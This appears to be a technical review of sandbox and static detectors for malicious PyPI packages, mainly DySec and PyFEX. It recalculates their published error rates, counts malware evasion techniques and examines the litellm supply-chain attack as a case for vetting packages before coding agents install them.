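Douglas recommends waiting three days before installing a new release, because most malicious packages receive an OSV record within that time, but gives no data for this estimate. An agent that can't wait that long could test the package on demand. OpenSSF supplies a script that runs Package Analysis on a single named package, or on an archive already on the user's computer. This avoids the registry-wide queue and can test the exact file the agent is about to install. A test as long as OSCAR's average would fit within the ten minutes that Claude Code allows most hooks by default. But the script only records the package's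 activity, so the hook would need its own rules for deciding whether that activity is malicious.

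## DySec: judging a package by its behaviour during installation

A sandbox that records an install still needs a way to decide whether the record looks malicious. OSCAR's developers wrote rules for this by hand, while *DySec* (Mehedi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning. The team installed thousands of malicious and harmless PyPI packages, recorded each installation, and trained a classifier on the recordings. It describes the recordings in *QUT-DV25*, the dataset it published.

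### Two minutes on a Raspberry Pi

The team used 16 Raspberry Pi 4 machines, which are small single-board computers, on a private network with its own router. A script handled each package as follows:

1. It copied the package's archive to a randomly chosen machine.
2. It created a fresh Python environment there.
3. It started four tracing tools.
4. It ran `pip install` on the archive.
5. It ran `pip list` to check that the package was there.
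6. It stopped the tools, collected their logs and deleted the package.

DySec traced each package for 120 seconds, which covered the installation and anything that kept running just afterwards. At that rate, tracing all 14,271 packages on 16 machines takes at least 30 hours.

The tools rely on eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, without changes to the kernel or the package. For example, opensnoop logs every file a process tries to open, and tcpconnect logs every outgoing network connection.

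The script never imports the package or calls its functions. *QUT-DV25* refers to "post-install-time" traces, but these cover only the rest of the 120 seconds. The `pip list` step starts Python again while the tools are running, so code in a `.pth` file would probably run and appear in the logs. Mehedi and colleagues concede that the method may miss malware that acts later.

The script also skips any archive that isn't a `.zip` or `.tar.gz` file, so it installs source distributions but not wheels. DySec's results therefore come from the format that gives an install-time sandbox the most to observe. That format matters in practice, since *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found that source distributions made up about 95% of downloads of the malicious packages it had discovered. But the litellm malware came in a wheel, and DySec's tests don't cover such cases.

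Like OSCAR, DySec runs on Linux, so it may miss malware written for Windows. Raspberry Pis also have ARM processors, which can't directly run programs compiled for the Intel and AMD processors in most PCs.

### The packages and their labels

The dataset contains 7,127 malicious and 7,144 harmless packages. The team gathered the malicious ones from security blogs, threat reports and existing collections, and checked that they were no longer on PyPI. It then searched PyPI for harmless packages with similar names.

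The team labelled packages using VirusTotal, the security company Snyk and a national vulnerability database. They labelled a package malicious if at least two of these sources classified it as malicious, and harmless only if all three classified it as harmless. People inspected the remaining packages.

The harmless half therefore consists of packages whose names resemble those of known malware, so it is not a random sample of PyPI. Many of these packages may be established projects that attackers wanted to imitate. A new, harmless package with an invented name could look quite different.

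About 12% of the packages did not install properly. The team kept them because a failed installation can still do damage. Nineteen malicious packages froze the machine, and one shut it down. But 161 malicious archives, and no harmless ones, lacked the setup files that pip needs to run installation code. A classifier that flags one of these has detected a broken archive rather than hostile behaviour. If the test set contains a proportionate share of these archives, they account for about 24 of its 1,069 malicious packages.

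### From a recording to 36 numbers

A recording can contain thousands of events, so the team condensed each recording into a fixed set of measurements, or features. They started with 62, dropped those that largely duplicated others or contributed little, and kept 36. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with each kind of trace alone.

| Trace | What the features describe | Features | Accuracy alone |
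|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Short sequences of system calls | 10 | 94.62% |
| Opened files | Number of files opened in each main directory | 7 | 93.55% |
| File activity | Which processes read and write data, and how much | 5 | 92.01% |
| System calls | Kinds of request made to the kernel | 6 | 88.51% |
| Network | Addresses, ports and connection states | 5 | 83.74% |
| Dependencies | Other packages that the install brings in | 3 | 69.45% |
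| All six | | 36 | 95.99% |

One feature counts the files opened under `/root`, the administrator's home directory. In the team's example, the two files are pip's configuration, which is harmless to read, and the list of SSH keys that may log in as administrator. Malware could add its own key to that list to keep access to the machine. The feature records only the number of files, so two harmless files would also give a value of 2.

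Another feature describes the network ports that the installation contacted on other machines. Secure web traffic, including downloads from PyPI, normally uses port 443. Few installations have a good reason to contact port 6667, which is normally used for IRC, an old chat system that attackers have also used to control infected machines.

The pattern features capture the order of events. A program that calls `socket`, `bind` and `listen` in sequence opens a port and waits for another machine to connect. If it then calls `accept` and `execve`, it takes the connection and starts another program, which is how some backdoors give an attacker a command line.

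Other patterns are harder to interpret. Mehedi and colleagues' top-ranked pattern is a file lookup that fails with a "file not found" error, which they take as a sign of malware probing the system. Ordinary Python programs cause the same error, because Python looks for a module in several folders in turn. Broken archives could cause it too.

Network activity was also a weaker signal than the number of files opened, although OSCAR and SafeDep both monitor connections closely. File counts tend to rise with a package's size and number of dependencies. If the malicious packages were mostly small, the classifier may have partly learned to recognise small packages, and could wrongly flag small, harmless new projects.

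The team tried four kinds of classifier, and a random forest did best. It had 100 decision trees, each of which applies up to eight yes-or-no tests in sequence, such as whether the installation opened more than a certain number of files under `/root`. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, so the trees tend to make different mistakes, and the forest combines their predictions.

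Mehedi and colleagues used 70% of the packages for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. Malware collections contain many near-copies, so some test packages may have closely resembled training packages.

### Recalculating the error rates

The random forest classified 95.99% of the test packages correctly. The team also trained classifiers on features of the packages' code, following an earlier study, and the best of these classified 95.32% correctly. The difference is 14 packages out of 2,141, which could easily be chance.

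Mehedi and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1.6% and a false negative rate of 2.4% for DySec, but they divided the errors by all 2,141 test packages instead of by the number of harmless or malicious ones. DySec flagged 34 of the 1,072 harmless packages and missed 52 of the 1,069 malicious ones. Its false positive rate is therefore 3.2% and its false negative rate 4.9%, about twice the published figures.

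Recalculating the other results the same way shows how little the two approaches differed in this test.

| Classifier | False alarms, behaviour | Misses, behaviour | False alarms, code | Misses, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 34 (3.2%) | 52 (4.9%) | 30 (2.8%) | 74 (6.9%) |
| Support vector machine | 63 (5.9%) | 38 (3.6%) | 58 (5.4%) | 42 (3.9%) |
| Decision tree | 17 (1.6%) | 111 (10.4%) | 18 (1.7%) | 86 (8.0%) |
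| Gradient boosting | 18 (1.7%) | 108 (10.1%) | 18 (1.7%) | 91 (8.5%) |

Three of the four classifiers had slightly higher overall accuracy with code features than with behaviour features, while the random forest was more accurate with behaviour features. The code-based support vector machine, the most accurate static model, missed 10 fewer malicious packages than DySec's random forest but raised 24 more false alarms. Classifiers that used only package details, such as the description and author, did much worse. The best of them flagged 13% of harmless packages and missed 18% of malicious ones.

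*QUT-DV25* reports the same experiment with different error rates. Its results table gives the random forest a false alarm rate of 3.23% and a miss rate of 4.74%, close to the recalculated values. But its text gives 1.74%, which is the decision tree's rate, and 3.64%, which is the support vector machine's.

### Newer malware and the 78.65% claim

The team also tested DySec on 500 popular harmless packages and 500 malicious ones that security companies and news sites had recently reported. The malicious packages dated from July to November 2024, later than the training data. DySec flagged 13 of the harmless packages (2.6%) and missed 19 of the malicious ones (3.8%).

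The paper's best-known claim, that DySec reduces misses by 78.65% compared with static analysis, comes from this test. DySec missed 19 packages, while a code-based decision tree missed 89. The best static model, a code-based random forest, missed 70, so the reduction compared with that model was 73%. The abstract also gives the claim alongside the 95.99% accuracy from the main test. In the main test, DySec's random forest had 30% fewer misses than the code-based one, but more than the code-based support vector machine. The journal version, *DySec* (Mehedi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), still gives the 78.65% figure.

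Even so, a 73% reduction is large, and this is the better evidence for watching behaviour. On newer malware, the code-based random forest's miss rate rose from 7% to 14%, while DySec's fell slightly. Attackers may find it easier to rewrite their code than to change what it has to do.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* found a similar decline in GuardDog, which caught 94% of the malicious packages in the main test but only 68% of newer ones. PyGuard, the paper's own detector, also uses static analysis, with a language model to interpret sequences of actions in the code, and it still caught 94% of the newer malware. Static analysis can therefore perform better on new malware than DySec's comparison models did.

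### Eleven popular packages

Mehedi and colleagues further examined 11 of the popular packages that DySec had flagged. They concluded that five were harmless and reported the other six to PyPI for behaviour such as data theft, port scanning and remote access. PyPI's maintainers removed four and disputed the reports on the other two.

One of the disputed packages was PySocks, a library for sending connections through a proxy. The maintainers replied that this was its intended purpose. It is also unclear how a recording of the installation could have revealed the proxying, since a library like this normally opens connections only when a program uses it. The team may have arrived at that explanation afterwards, when they inspected the package manually. The other disputed package included a copy of Netcat, a network tool that attackers often use, but the maintainers found nothing malicious about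 the copy.

The four removals show that DySec can find malware others have overlooked. They also mean that some packages in the harmless group were mislabelled. Without those four packages, the forest's false alarm rate in this test would be about 1.8% instead of 2.6%.

These four packages were probably not widely used, even though the team drew the group from popular packages. According to the abstract of *QUT-DV25*, each had thousands of downloads, but even Lanyado's empty test package had more than 30,000 in three months.

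### How many alarms would be right

Half of the packages in DySec's main test were malicious, a far higher share than on PyPI, so fewer of its alarms there would be right. If *p* is the share of packages that are malicious, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose DySec tests 10,000 packages, of which 100 (1%) are malicious. It would catch about 95 of these and flag about 314 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 23% of its 409 alarms would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of malicious packages.

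| Malicious share | Malicious, caught | Malicious, missed | Harmless, flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 317 | 3% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 314 | 23% |
| 10% | 951 | 49 | 285 | 77% |
| 50%, as in the test | 4,757 | 243 | 159 | 97% |

Published figures suggest that the first row is about right for everything uploaded to PyPI. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, or about 0.1% of those examined. The true share is somewhat higher if the detector missed any malicious packages.

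The share of malicious packages may be higher among brand-new packages. PyGuard scanned 8,249 new packages over three months in 2024 and found 219 (2.7%) that PyPI confirmed as malicious. At that rate, about 45% of DySec's alarms would be correct. But 8,249 looks low for three months of new PyPI projects, so PyGuard may have scanned only some of them.

Nobody knows what share of packages registered under invented names is malicious, and that is the figure that matters for slopsquatting. Churilov's one known case of malware among 25 registrations would suggest 4%, but most of the other packages were not inspected. The share could also rise quickly if attackers began to register many such names.

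An agent's user also needs to know how often a package that passes DySec's screening is malicious. If 1% of the packages screened are malicious, so are about one in 2,000 of those that pass. If 10% are malicious, so are about one in 180 of those that pass. These estimates assume that DySec makes errors at the same rate on new packages as it did in its evaluation, which nobody has checked.

### What PyPI's maintainers tolerate

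PyPI introduced its own malware checks in 2020 and later stopped using them. The security company Chainguard measured their accuracy in *Taming bad Python packages*. The check of `setup.py` files flagged 59% of 168 malicious packages, but also 15% of 986 randomly chosen packages and 33% of 1,430 popular ones. Assuming 20,000 releases a week, 20 of them malicious, Chainguard estimated that an analyst would face more than 4,000 false alarms a week. At the 15% rate for random packages, there would be about 3,000.

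DySec would do much better under the same assumptions, catching 19 of the 20 malicious releases and raising about 634 false alarms. PyPI's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, would still have to investigate about 90 false alarms a day.

In interviews for the study *Bad Snakes*, PyPI administrators and maintainers said that even a false alarm rate of 0.01% would be too high for a scanner. That rate would produce about two false alarms in a week of 20,000 releases. DySec's rate is more than 300 times as high. Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories*, a summary of the research, describes the required rate as "effectively zero".

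The maintainers were so strict because they had other security projects, such as package signing and stronger logins, and because most malicious packages reached few real users. Outside researchers were also already running scanners at their own expense and sending PyPI the results. These researchers deal with the false alarms before the maintainers see a report.

The three static tools that Chainguard tested caught very little malware once they required enough evidence to keep the number of false alarms manageable. DySec might do better, because a malicious package scored higher than a harmless one in 99.37% of all possible pairs in its main test. But its published tables give error rates at only one setting, so they don't show how much malware it would miss with a false alarm rate of 0.1% or 0.01%.

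*One Detector Fits All* shows that the right false alarm rate for a detector depends on who has to handle the alarms. The researchers set theirs to 0.1% for PyPI's maintainers, which led to about two false alarms a day. They allowed 10% for a large software company that monitored 1,596 packages, and its security team still had only 1.24 false alarms a day to examine.

A coding agent's situation is closer to the company's because it tests only the packages it is about to install. At DySec's false-positive rate, it would block about one harmless package in 32. A developer might accept that if the agent rarely needs an unfamiliar package, or if it can easily use a well-known one instead.

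A reviewer also needs to know what caused an alarm. Chainguard recommends specific explanations, such as which domains a package contacted, over a count of alerts. DySec's random forest produces a score from 36 numbers, many of them simple counts, so a reviewer would have to search DySec's logs to find which file or connection caused the alarm.

### Analysis time per package

The first version of the DySec paper reports a latency of less than 0.5 seconds, which the journal version describes as inference time after feature extraction. This covers only the classifier's work on the 36 features and excludes the 120 seconds of tracing, so an agent would have to wait at least two minutes for a new DySec test.

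*Cutting the Gordian Knot* measured the average time several other tools took. The table adds DySec's tracing time and the OSCAR average given earlier. Both come from other studies with different packages and hardware, so small differences mean little.

| Tool | How it examines a package | Time per package |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit4Mal | Checks code against rules | 1.5 seconds |
| OSSGadget | Checks code against rules | 4.1 seconds |
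| GuardDog | Checks code against rules | 25.1 seconds |
| PyGuard | Compares code with known patterns, with help from a language model | 34.1 seconds |
| DySec | Installs the package | At least 120 seconds |
| SocketAI | Has language models read the code | 164.7 seconds |
| OSCAR | Installs and imports the package, then calls its functions | 165 seconds |
| Hercule | Analyses the program's structure without running it | 578.7 seconds |

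Documentation for Hercule, the slowest tool in the table, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, states that the tool performs no dynamic analysis. Its time of nearly ten minutes therefore doesn't show how long a behavioural test takes. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* calls Hercule a dynamic tool when reporting this time, but elsewhere describes it as static analysis. *Detecting Python Malware in the Software Supply Chain with Program Analysis* (2025), which introduced Hercule, presents it as a program analysis tool that also examines a package's dependencies.

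PyGuard needed only 8.8 seconds for a malicious package, well below its overall average. Harmless packages take longer because they are usually larger and have more code to check. An agent will presumably request mostly harmless packages, so its user would usually face the longer wait. Each PyGuard test cost about 2 cents in model fees, compared with 16 cents for SocketAI.

DySec's fixed tracing time makes the wait easier to plan for. DySec's test, like OSCAR's, would fit within Claude Code's default time limit for most hooks. With 16 machines, DySec could trace at most 11,520 packages a day, slightly more than the 10,700 files PyPI received on an average day in 2025. That leaves almost no time for copying files and resetting machines between tests.

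A gate also needs a rule for tests that don't finish in time. In the experiments for *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Hercule exceeded a one-hour limit on 112 packages in the main test set. The researchers counted all of them as harmless, but three were malicious.

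## What an install-time sandbox misses: the PyFEX tests

Malware can evade detection in a sandbox by acting after the test ends or by doing nothing on the test machine. *PyFEX*, from June 2026, is the main public attempt to measure how often Python malware does this. It compares its own detector with OpenSSF's Package Analysis and four static tools on a cleaned collection of known malware.

### How 10,920 samples became 2,961

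The team started with 10,920 PyPI packages that earlier academic and security projects had labelled malicious. It ran its own detector on them, inspected the apparent failures by hand, and found that 112 packages were harmless. Of these, 53 only printed text, 22 contained executable files that their Python code never used, 16 were empty, and 7 told users to install a correctly named package instead. The collection's maintainers have confirmed the labelling errors.

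The team suspects that automatic collection caused many of them. When one version of a package turns out to be malicious, PyPI often removes every version, and a collector may then label the harmless earlier ones malicious too.

Near-copies were a much bigger problem, because attackers often upload the same program many times with small changes, such as different variable names. The team compared how the functions in each package called one another and kept one package from each matching group. That left 2,961 of the 10,808 malicious packages, or 27%. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* had found a similar ratio, with 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code in 8,543 packages, but the two collections overlap, so this is not independent confirmation. Some copies probably remain, because the comparison treats two packages as different if their encoded payloads differ slightly.

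Near-copies can distort a detector's score. Suppose a collection of 100 packages contains one program that an attacker uploaded 74 times and 26 programs that appear once each. A detector that recognises the first program and half of the others catches 87 of the 100 packages, but only 14 of the 27 programs. If it missed the first program instead, it would catch 13 packages. A score on data that still contains near-copies therefore depends heavily on which attackers uploaded the most copies.

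GuardDog's scores suggest that this matters in practice. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* kept the near-copies in its main test, where GuardDog caught 94% of the malicious packages. The scanner caught only 77% in the cleaned set, though different packages or a different version of GuardDog may explain part of the gap. Near-copies could also make OSCAR's and DySec's miss rates too low, since both teams drew on existing malware collections.

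The 112 wrong labels matter less because they make up only 1% of the collection. But a perfect detector would have caught only 99.0% of the supposed malware, so the original labels were too inaccurate to tell the best tools apart.

### Package Analysis with and without static data

The team tested each tool on the 2,961 malicious packages and an equal number of popular harmless ones. It reports precision, the share of flagged packages that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious packages that the tool flags. The miss rate is 100% minus the recall. Because the two groups were the same size, the false alarm rate also follows from the published figures:

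false alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

| Tool | What it judges | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyFEXScan, the team's own detector | Records of forced runs | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| Malguard | Code | 94.7% | 89.5% | 5.0% |
| Package Analysis, all data | Sandbox records and static data | 93.6% | 83.8% | 5.7% |
| EA4MP | Code and package details | 91.3% | 86.0% | 8.2% |
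| GuardDog | Code and package details | 86.4% | 77.0% | 12.1% |
| Bandit4Mal | Code | 83.8% | 71.8% | 13.9% |
| Package Analysis, dynamic data only | Sandbox records | 50.0% | 45.2% | 45.2% |

Using only its sandbox records, Package Analysis flagged 45.2% of the malicious packages and the same share of the harmless ones, which is no better than flagging the same number at random. Static data raised its recall to 83.8% and cut its false alarm rate to 5.7%.

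The team attributes this to evasion, having found that 59% of the malicious packages either check their surroundings before acting or hide their harmful code in functions that an ordinary test never calls. By its account, the sandbox then records nothing unusual, and the system has to rely on the static data.

Package Analysis's verdicts had no connection with whether a package was malicious. Evasion can't be the main problem, because it can explain missed malware but not false alarms on harmless packages, which have no malicious behavior to hide.

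The fault may lie in how the records were judged. *Towards Classifying Benign And Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning* (2025) points out that Package Analysis produces raw records that need further work before anyone can call a package malicious. OpenSSF applies its own rules to these records, but the PyFEX team gave them to the language model GPT-5. Ordinary installs also run commands and change files, so a model without a baseline of normal behaviour could easily misread the records. PyFEXScan used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, but its prompt explained how to interpret PyFEX's records. The PyFEX paper doesn't print the prompt for GPT-5.

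Other studies have found such records more useful. Mehedi and colleagues classified about 96% of packages correctly from the installation alone, although their data may have included many near-copies. Vu and colleagues adapted Package Analysis and also report that it reveals what malicious packages do.

The team writes that the combined version of Package Analysis generally outperforms purely static tools. It beat GuardDog and Bandit4Mal, but Malguard had higher precision and recall, and EA4MP had higher recall. The team didn't test GPT-5 on the static data alone, so the results don't show whether the sandbox records added anything.

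### Old samples and dead servers

The team that ran this comparison also built PyFEXScan, and its method for correcting labels may have favoured that tool. The team looked for wrong labels only among packages where PyFEXScan disagreed with the label. If a harmless package was labelled malicious and PyFEXScan also flagged it, the package would have stayed in the malicious set and counted as a correct detection. There may be few such cases, but nobody has counted them.

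The age of the samples probably had a larger effect. Much malware contacts a control server, through which the attacker sends it instructions or further code. When the team tried the control servers in its records, only 29 still responded. The team doesn't give the total, but says the vast majority were offline or seized.

When a control server is dead, a sandbox can still record the attempt to connect, but it can't record what the server's code would have done. Some programs also crash at that point, before their later steps run. A package that an attacker uploaded an hour ago probably has a working server, so its behaviour in a sandbox would be easier to recognise. The test may therefore understate how well Package Analysis would protect a coding agent from a newly registered package.

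Neither Package Analysis nor OSCAR seems to have a published miss rate for fresh uploads. The 45.2% result is therefore weak evidence about how much a well-run sandbox would miss today. The study's counts of evasion techniques are more useful, because they don't depend on GPT-5's reading of the Package Analysis records.

### Malware that stays quiet during a test

PyFEX forces hidden code to run, so its records show what malware checks or waits for before it acts. The table gives the share of packages in the cleaned collection that use each technique. The shares overlap because one package can use several.

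| What the package does | Packages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a particular program or its files | 664 | 22.4% |
| Acts only when a program calls one of its functions | 564 | 19.0% |
| Checks the operating system | 486 | 16.4% |
| Waits before acting | 345 | 11.7% |
| Checks the network | 218 | 7.4% |
| Looks for debugging tools | 206 | 7.0% |
| Looks for sandbox tools | 184 | 6.2% |
| Checks the hardware | 93 | 3.1% |
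| Looks for signs of a human user | 46 | 1.6% |
| Loads some modules only under certain conditions | 30 | 1.0% |

The paper prints 13.2% for packages that wait, but 345 of 2,961 is 11.7%.

Many of these checks have an ordinary purpose. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), which classifies malicious code in Python packages, notes that attackers restrict code to one operating system partly to avoid errors on the others. Hiding from a sandbox is an added benefit. Guo and colleagues found at least 428 malicious packages that targeted Windows, compared with 43 for Linux and 19 for macOS. The Windows packages do little in a Linux sandbox such as OSCAR's or DySec's.

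For a coding agent, this is a problem only if the sandbox and the developer's machine differ. If both run Linux, a package that attacks only Windows is harmless to that developer, so passing it is correct. The same result would be wrong for a colleague who uses Windows.

Checks for a particular program are harder to counter. Malware that steals Discord login tokens may stop in an empty container because it finds nothing to steal, but the developer's own machine probably has a browser, chat programs and saved passwords. A sandbox operator can install decoys, but the PyFEX paper calls perfectly imitating a real user's machine "an intractable arms race".

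Malware can evade a sandbox by waiting until the test ends. DySec stops recording after two minutes, and Package Analysis limits its execution phase to ten seconds by default. A longer test would catch some of this malware, but the agent would also have to wait longer for every harmless package.

Malware hides from code scanners much more often than from sandboxes. In the same collection, 76.8% of packages executed code stored as text strings and 55.8% encoded some of their contents, but neither method hides what the code does once it runs.

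These shares come from past malware, and few of its targets would have tested a package in a sandbox before installing it. If coding agents did so routinely, attackers would have more reason to delay their code or make it depend on the victim's machine.

### Three counts of when malware acts

Three studies have counted when malicious PyPI packages act. Their results look far apart, partly because PyFEX combines installation and import.

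| Study | Packages | At install | At import | Install or import | When called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2023 | 846 | 68.6% | 19.0% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, January 2026 | 219 | 94.4% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| *PyFEX*, June 2026 | 2,961 | Not given | Not given | 81.3% | 19.0% |

The last row adds up to slightly more than 100% because at least 11 packages act in both ways. The paper's table prints 82.32% instead of 81.3%, but the lower figure matches the paper's count of 2,408 packages and appears in its text.

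The highest install-time share, 94.4%, comes from the narrowest sample, 219 packages that PyGuard found between March and June 2024. A few attackers who uploaded many similar packages could dominate a sample from such a short period, and the packages PyGuard missed may have acted at stages other than installation. Guo and colleagues drew on more sources, including public malware reports and copies left on PyPI mirrors, but they could still have counted many similar packages separately.

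*PyFEX* removed most of those near-copies, so a hundred nearly identical install scripts would count once. Its tool also calls functions that nothing else in the package uses, so it is more likely to find malicious code in them. Both differences would raise the share of malware that acts when called.

The three figures don't show a trend. The second study appeared in 2026, but its packages date from 2024, and the PyFEX collection includes packages that Guo and colleagues had gathered for the first study.

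A sandbox that only installs packages would miss 31.4% of the malware in the first study and 5.6% in the second because of timing alone. If it also imported them, it would miss 12.4% and 1.4%, and about 19% of the PyFEX collection. Agents often import a package right after installing it, so a sandbox that protects them should at least import it too.

Calling functions is harder because some malware needs a specific input. In one package that posed as a calculator, the team found a payload that ran only for one input. The program listed thousands of sums with their answers instead of calculating them, and the malicious step was among them. A test that tried a few ordinary sums would almost certainly have missed it. The code was also long enough to overload a language model reading it.

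### Following both sides of every condition

PyFEX is designed to make these checks irrelevant. It is a modified Python interpreter (the program that runs Python code) that can force a package to run code it would normally skip.

Suppose a malicious package checks whether it is running in a sandbox and stops if it is. An ordinary interpreter follows only one path. PyFEX splits the process in two at the check. One copy stops, and the other continues as if the check had found no sandbox. The malicious code runs in the second copy, so the sandbox doesn't need to look like a real user's computer.

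The number of copies can grow quickly. Three checks in a row, each with separate code for Windows, macOS and Linux, create 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 paths. PyFEX therefore merges copies when their paths meet again and keeps the activity from all of them in one record. It used an average of 44 processes per package, compared with 955 in a simulation without merging. The 955 figure leaves out packages that created more than 100,000 processes.

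Forced code often crashes, because it may need a file that doesn't exist or a server that is down. PyFEX then supplies a stand-in object so the program can continue, and records where the missing value should have come from. For example, one malicious program looks for a Discord token, uses it to request the user's details, and sends those details to the attacker. If there is no token, an ordinary sandbox records only the failed search. PyFEX continues with a stand-in and records every step, including the final attempt to send the data.

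After the ordinary run, PyFEX calls each function that hasn't run, again using stand-ins where it lacks suitable inputs. The team reports that this step increased the number of executed statements by 47%. Continuing after errors added an average of 93 statements for packages that would otherwise have crashed. Following both branches of conditions added about 20 statements in packages that used evasion.

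PyFEXScan passes the resulting record to GPT-4.1-mini for a verdict. The record also shows where data came from, which can distinguish two packages that perform the same operations. In one campaign, attackers published a tool that downloaded and ran a program from an address the user supplied, and secretly did the same with an address hidden in its code. A harmless tool of this kind makes the same function calls, but PyFEX's record showed that one of the addresses had not come from the user.

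PyFEXScan had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 99.9%, so it missed about three of the 2,961 malicious packages and flagged about 27 of the harmless ones. The cleaning method may have slightly inflated these figures. The figures also measure the interpreter and the language model together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

### A 90-day run on PyPI

The team also ran PyFEXScan on new PyPI uploads for 90 days from August 1, 2025, scanning 50,427 packages, or about 560 a day. PyPI now receives more new projects than that, so the run probably covered only part of the registry.

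PyFEXScan flagged 222 packages, of which 212 were previously unknown malware. PyPI confirmed the findings and removed the packages. The packages had 91,648 downloads by the time PyFEXScan detected them, but many of those probably came from scanners and mirrors.

Ten harmless packages also raised alarms. Eight performed aggressive but legitimate tasks, such as stopping other programs or changing network settings. GPT-4.1-mini explained their behaviour correctly but still labelled them malicious. The other two were libraries for authorised security testing that included sample attack code, which PyFEX ran by calling every unused function.

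Ten false alarms among roughly 50,000 harmless packages is a rate of 0.02%, or one false alarm every nine days. That is twice the 0.01% that PyPI's administrators had described as too high, but far below the 0.9% in the laboratory test. The laboratory rate may be higher because that test used popular packages, which tend to be larger and trigger more alarms than new uploads. For a coding agent, either rate would cause few interruptions.

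The run gives no miss rate. The team found packages that PyPI had quarantined but PyFEXScan had passed, though it doesn't say how many. They included tools that try many possible account names on Instagram or Amazon's cloud service to see which exist. PyFEX had recorded this activity, but the language model did not classify it as malicious. Even with a more complete record, it is still necessary to decide what counts as harmful.

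An analysis averages about 75 seconds on a powerful desktop computer, less than half as long as OSCAR takes. Large libraries take longer because they contain more unused functions to call. At the average speed, one machine could have processed the 90-day sample in about 44 days. Testing every file that PyPI receives would take about ten machines. The paper doesn't report model fees.

PyFEX has blind spots of its own:

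- It can't reveal an encrypted payload if the key was on a server that no longer answers. It may still flag the attempt to fetch a key and run the decrypted code.
- It cuts off long loops so that the analysis can finish, and so may miss what would have happened later in the loop.
- It controls Python code, but not code written in languages such as C that a package includes in compiled form. It records only the calls between the two.

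An ordinary behavioural sandbox handles code in languages other than Python better than PyFEX does, because it records system calls from programs written in any language. It also records what happened under real conditions, while PyFEX includes paths that might never occur. The two methods could therefore complement each other.

### A verdict covers one file

Even a correct verdict applies only to the file that the sandbox tested, as the litellm attack shows. The malicious versions were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), from the library's maintainers, lists 20 earlier PyPI releases that they later found clean. They computed each archive's hash, searched it for signs of the attack, and compared its contents with the public source code. A sandbox would have been right to pass version 1.82.6, but that verdict would not have protected anyone who installed 1.82.7.

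PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of litellm installs during the attack did not specify a version and so fetched the latest automatically. A gate for coding agents needs to approve a hash, not just a version number, because one version can include a source distribution and several wheels, and testing one file doesn't clear the others. PyPI recommends lock files, which list the exact packages a project needs along with their hashes, whereas `pip freeze` records only names and versions.

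The approval also has to cover packages the agent didn't request. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how litellm reached one of its machines. A plugin in the coding tool Cursor depended on litellm, so the installer fetched both. A sandbox that tested only the plugin's own files would have missed the malicious code in litellm.

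### When the LiteLLM code ran

The litellm attack also shows why a clean installation is weak evidence that a wheel is safe, since a wheel runs none of its own code during installation. In version 1.82.8, the malicious code ran at every Python start-up. It started another Python process, which ran the code again, and the repeated launches crashed FutureSearch's machine. According to *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), by the monitoring and security software company Datadog, the code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported litellm's proxy module. The same attackers then compromised telnyx, a library for telephone services, with code that ran on import.

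| Release | When the malicious code ran | What a sandbox had to do after the install |
|---|---|---|
| litellm 1.82.7 | When a program imported the proxy module | Import the proxy module |
| litellm 1.82.8 | Every time Python started | Start Python again |
| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | When a program imported the package | Import the package |

Importing litellm 1.82.7 might not have been enough to trigger its malicious code, because a program can load a package's main module without loading all the others. OSCAR imports every module it finds to cover such cases, which adds little work to a test that already has to install the package.
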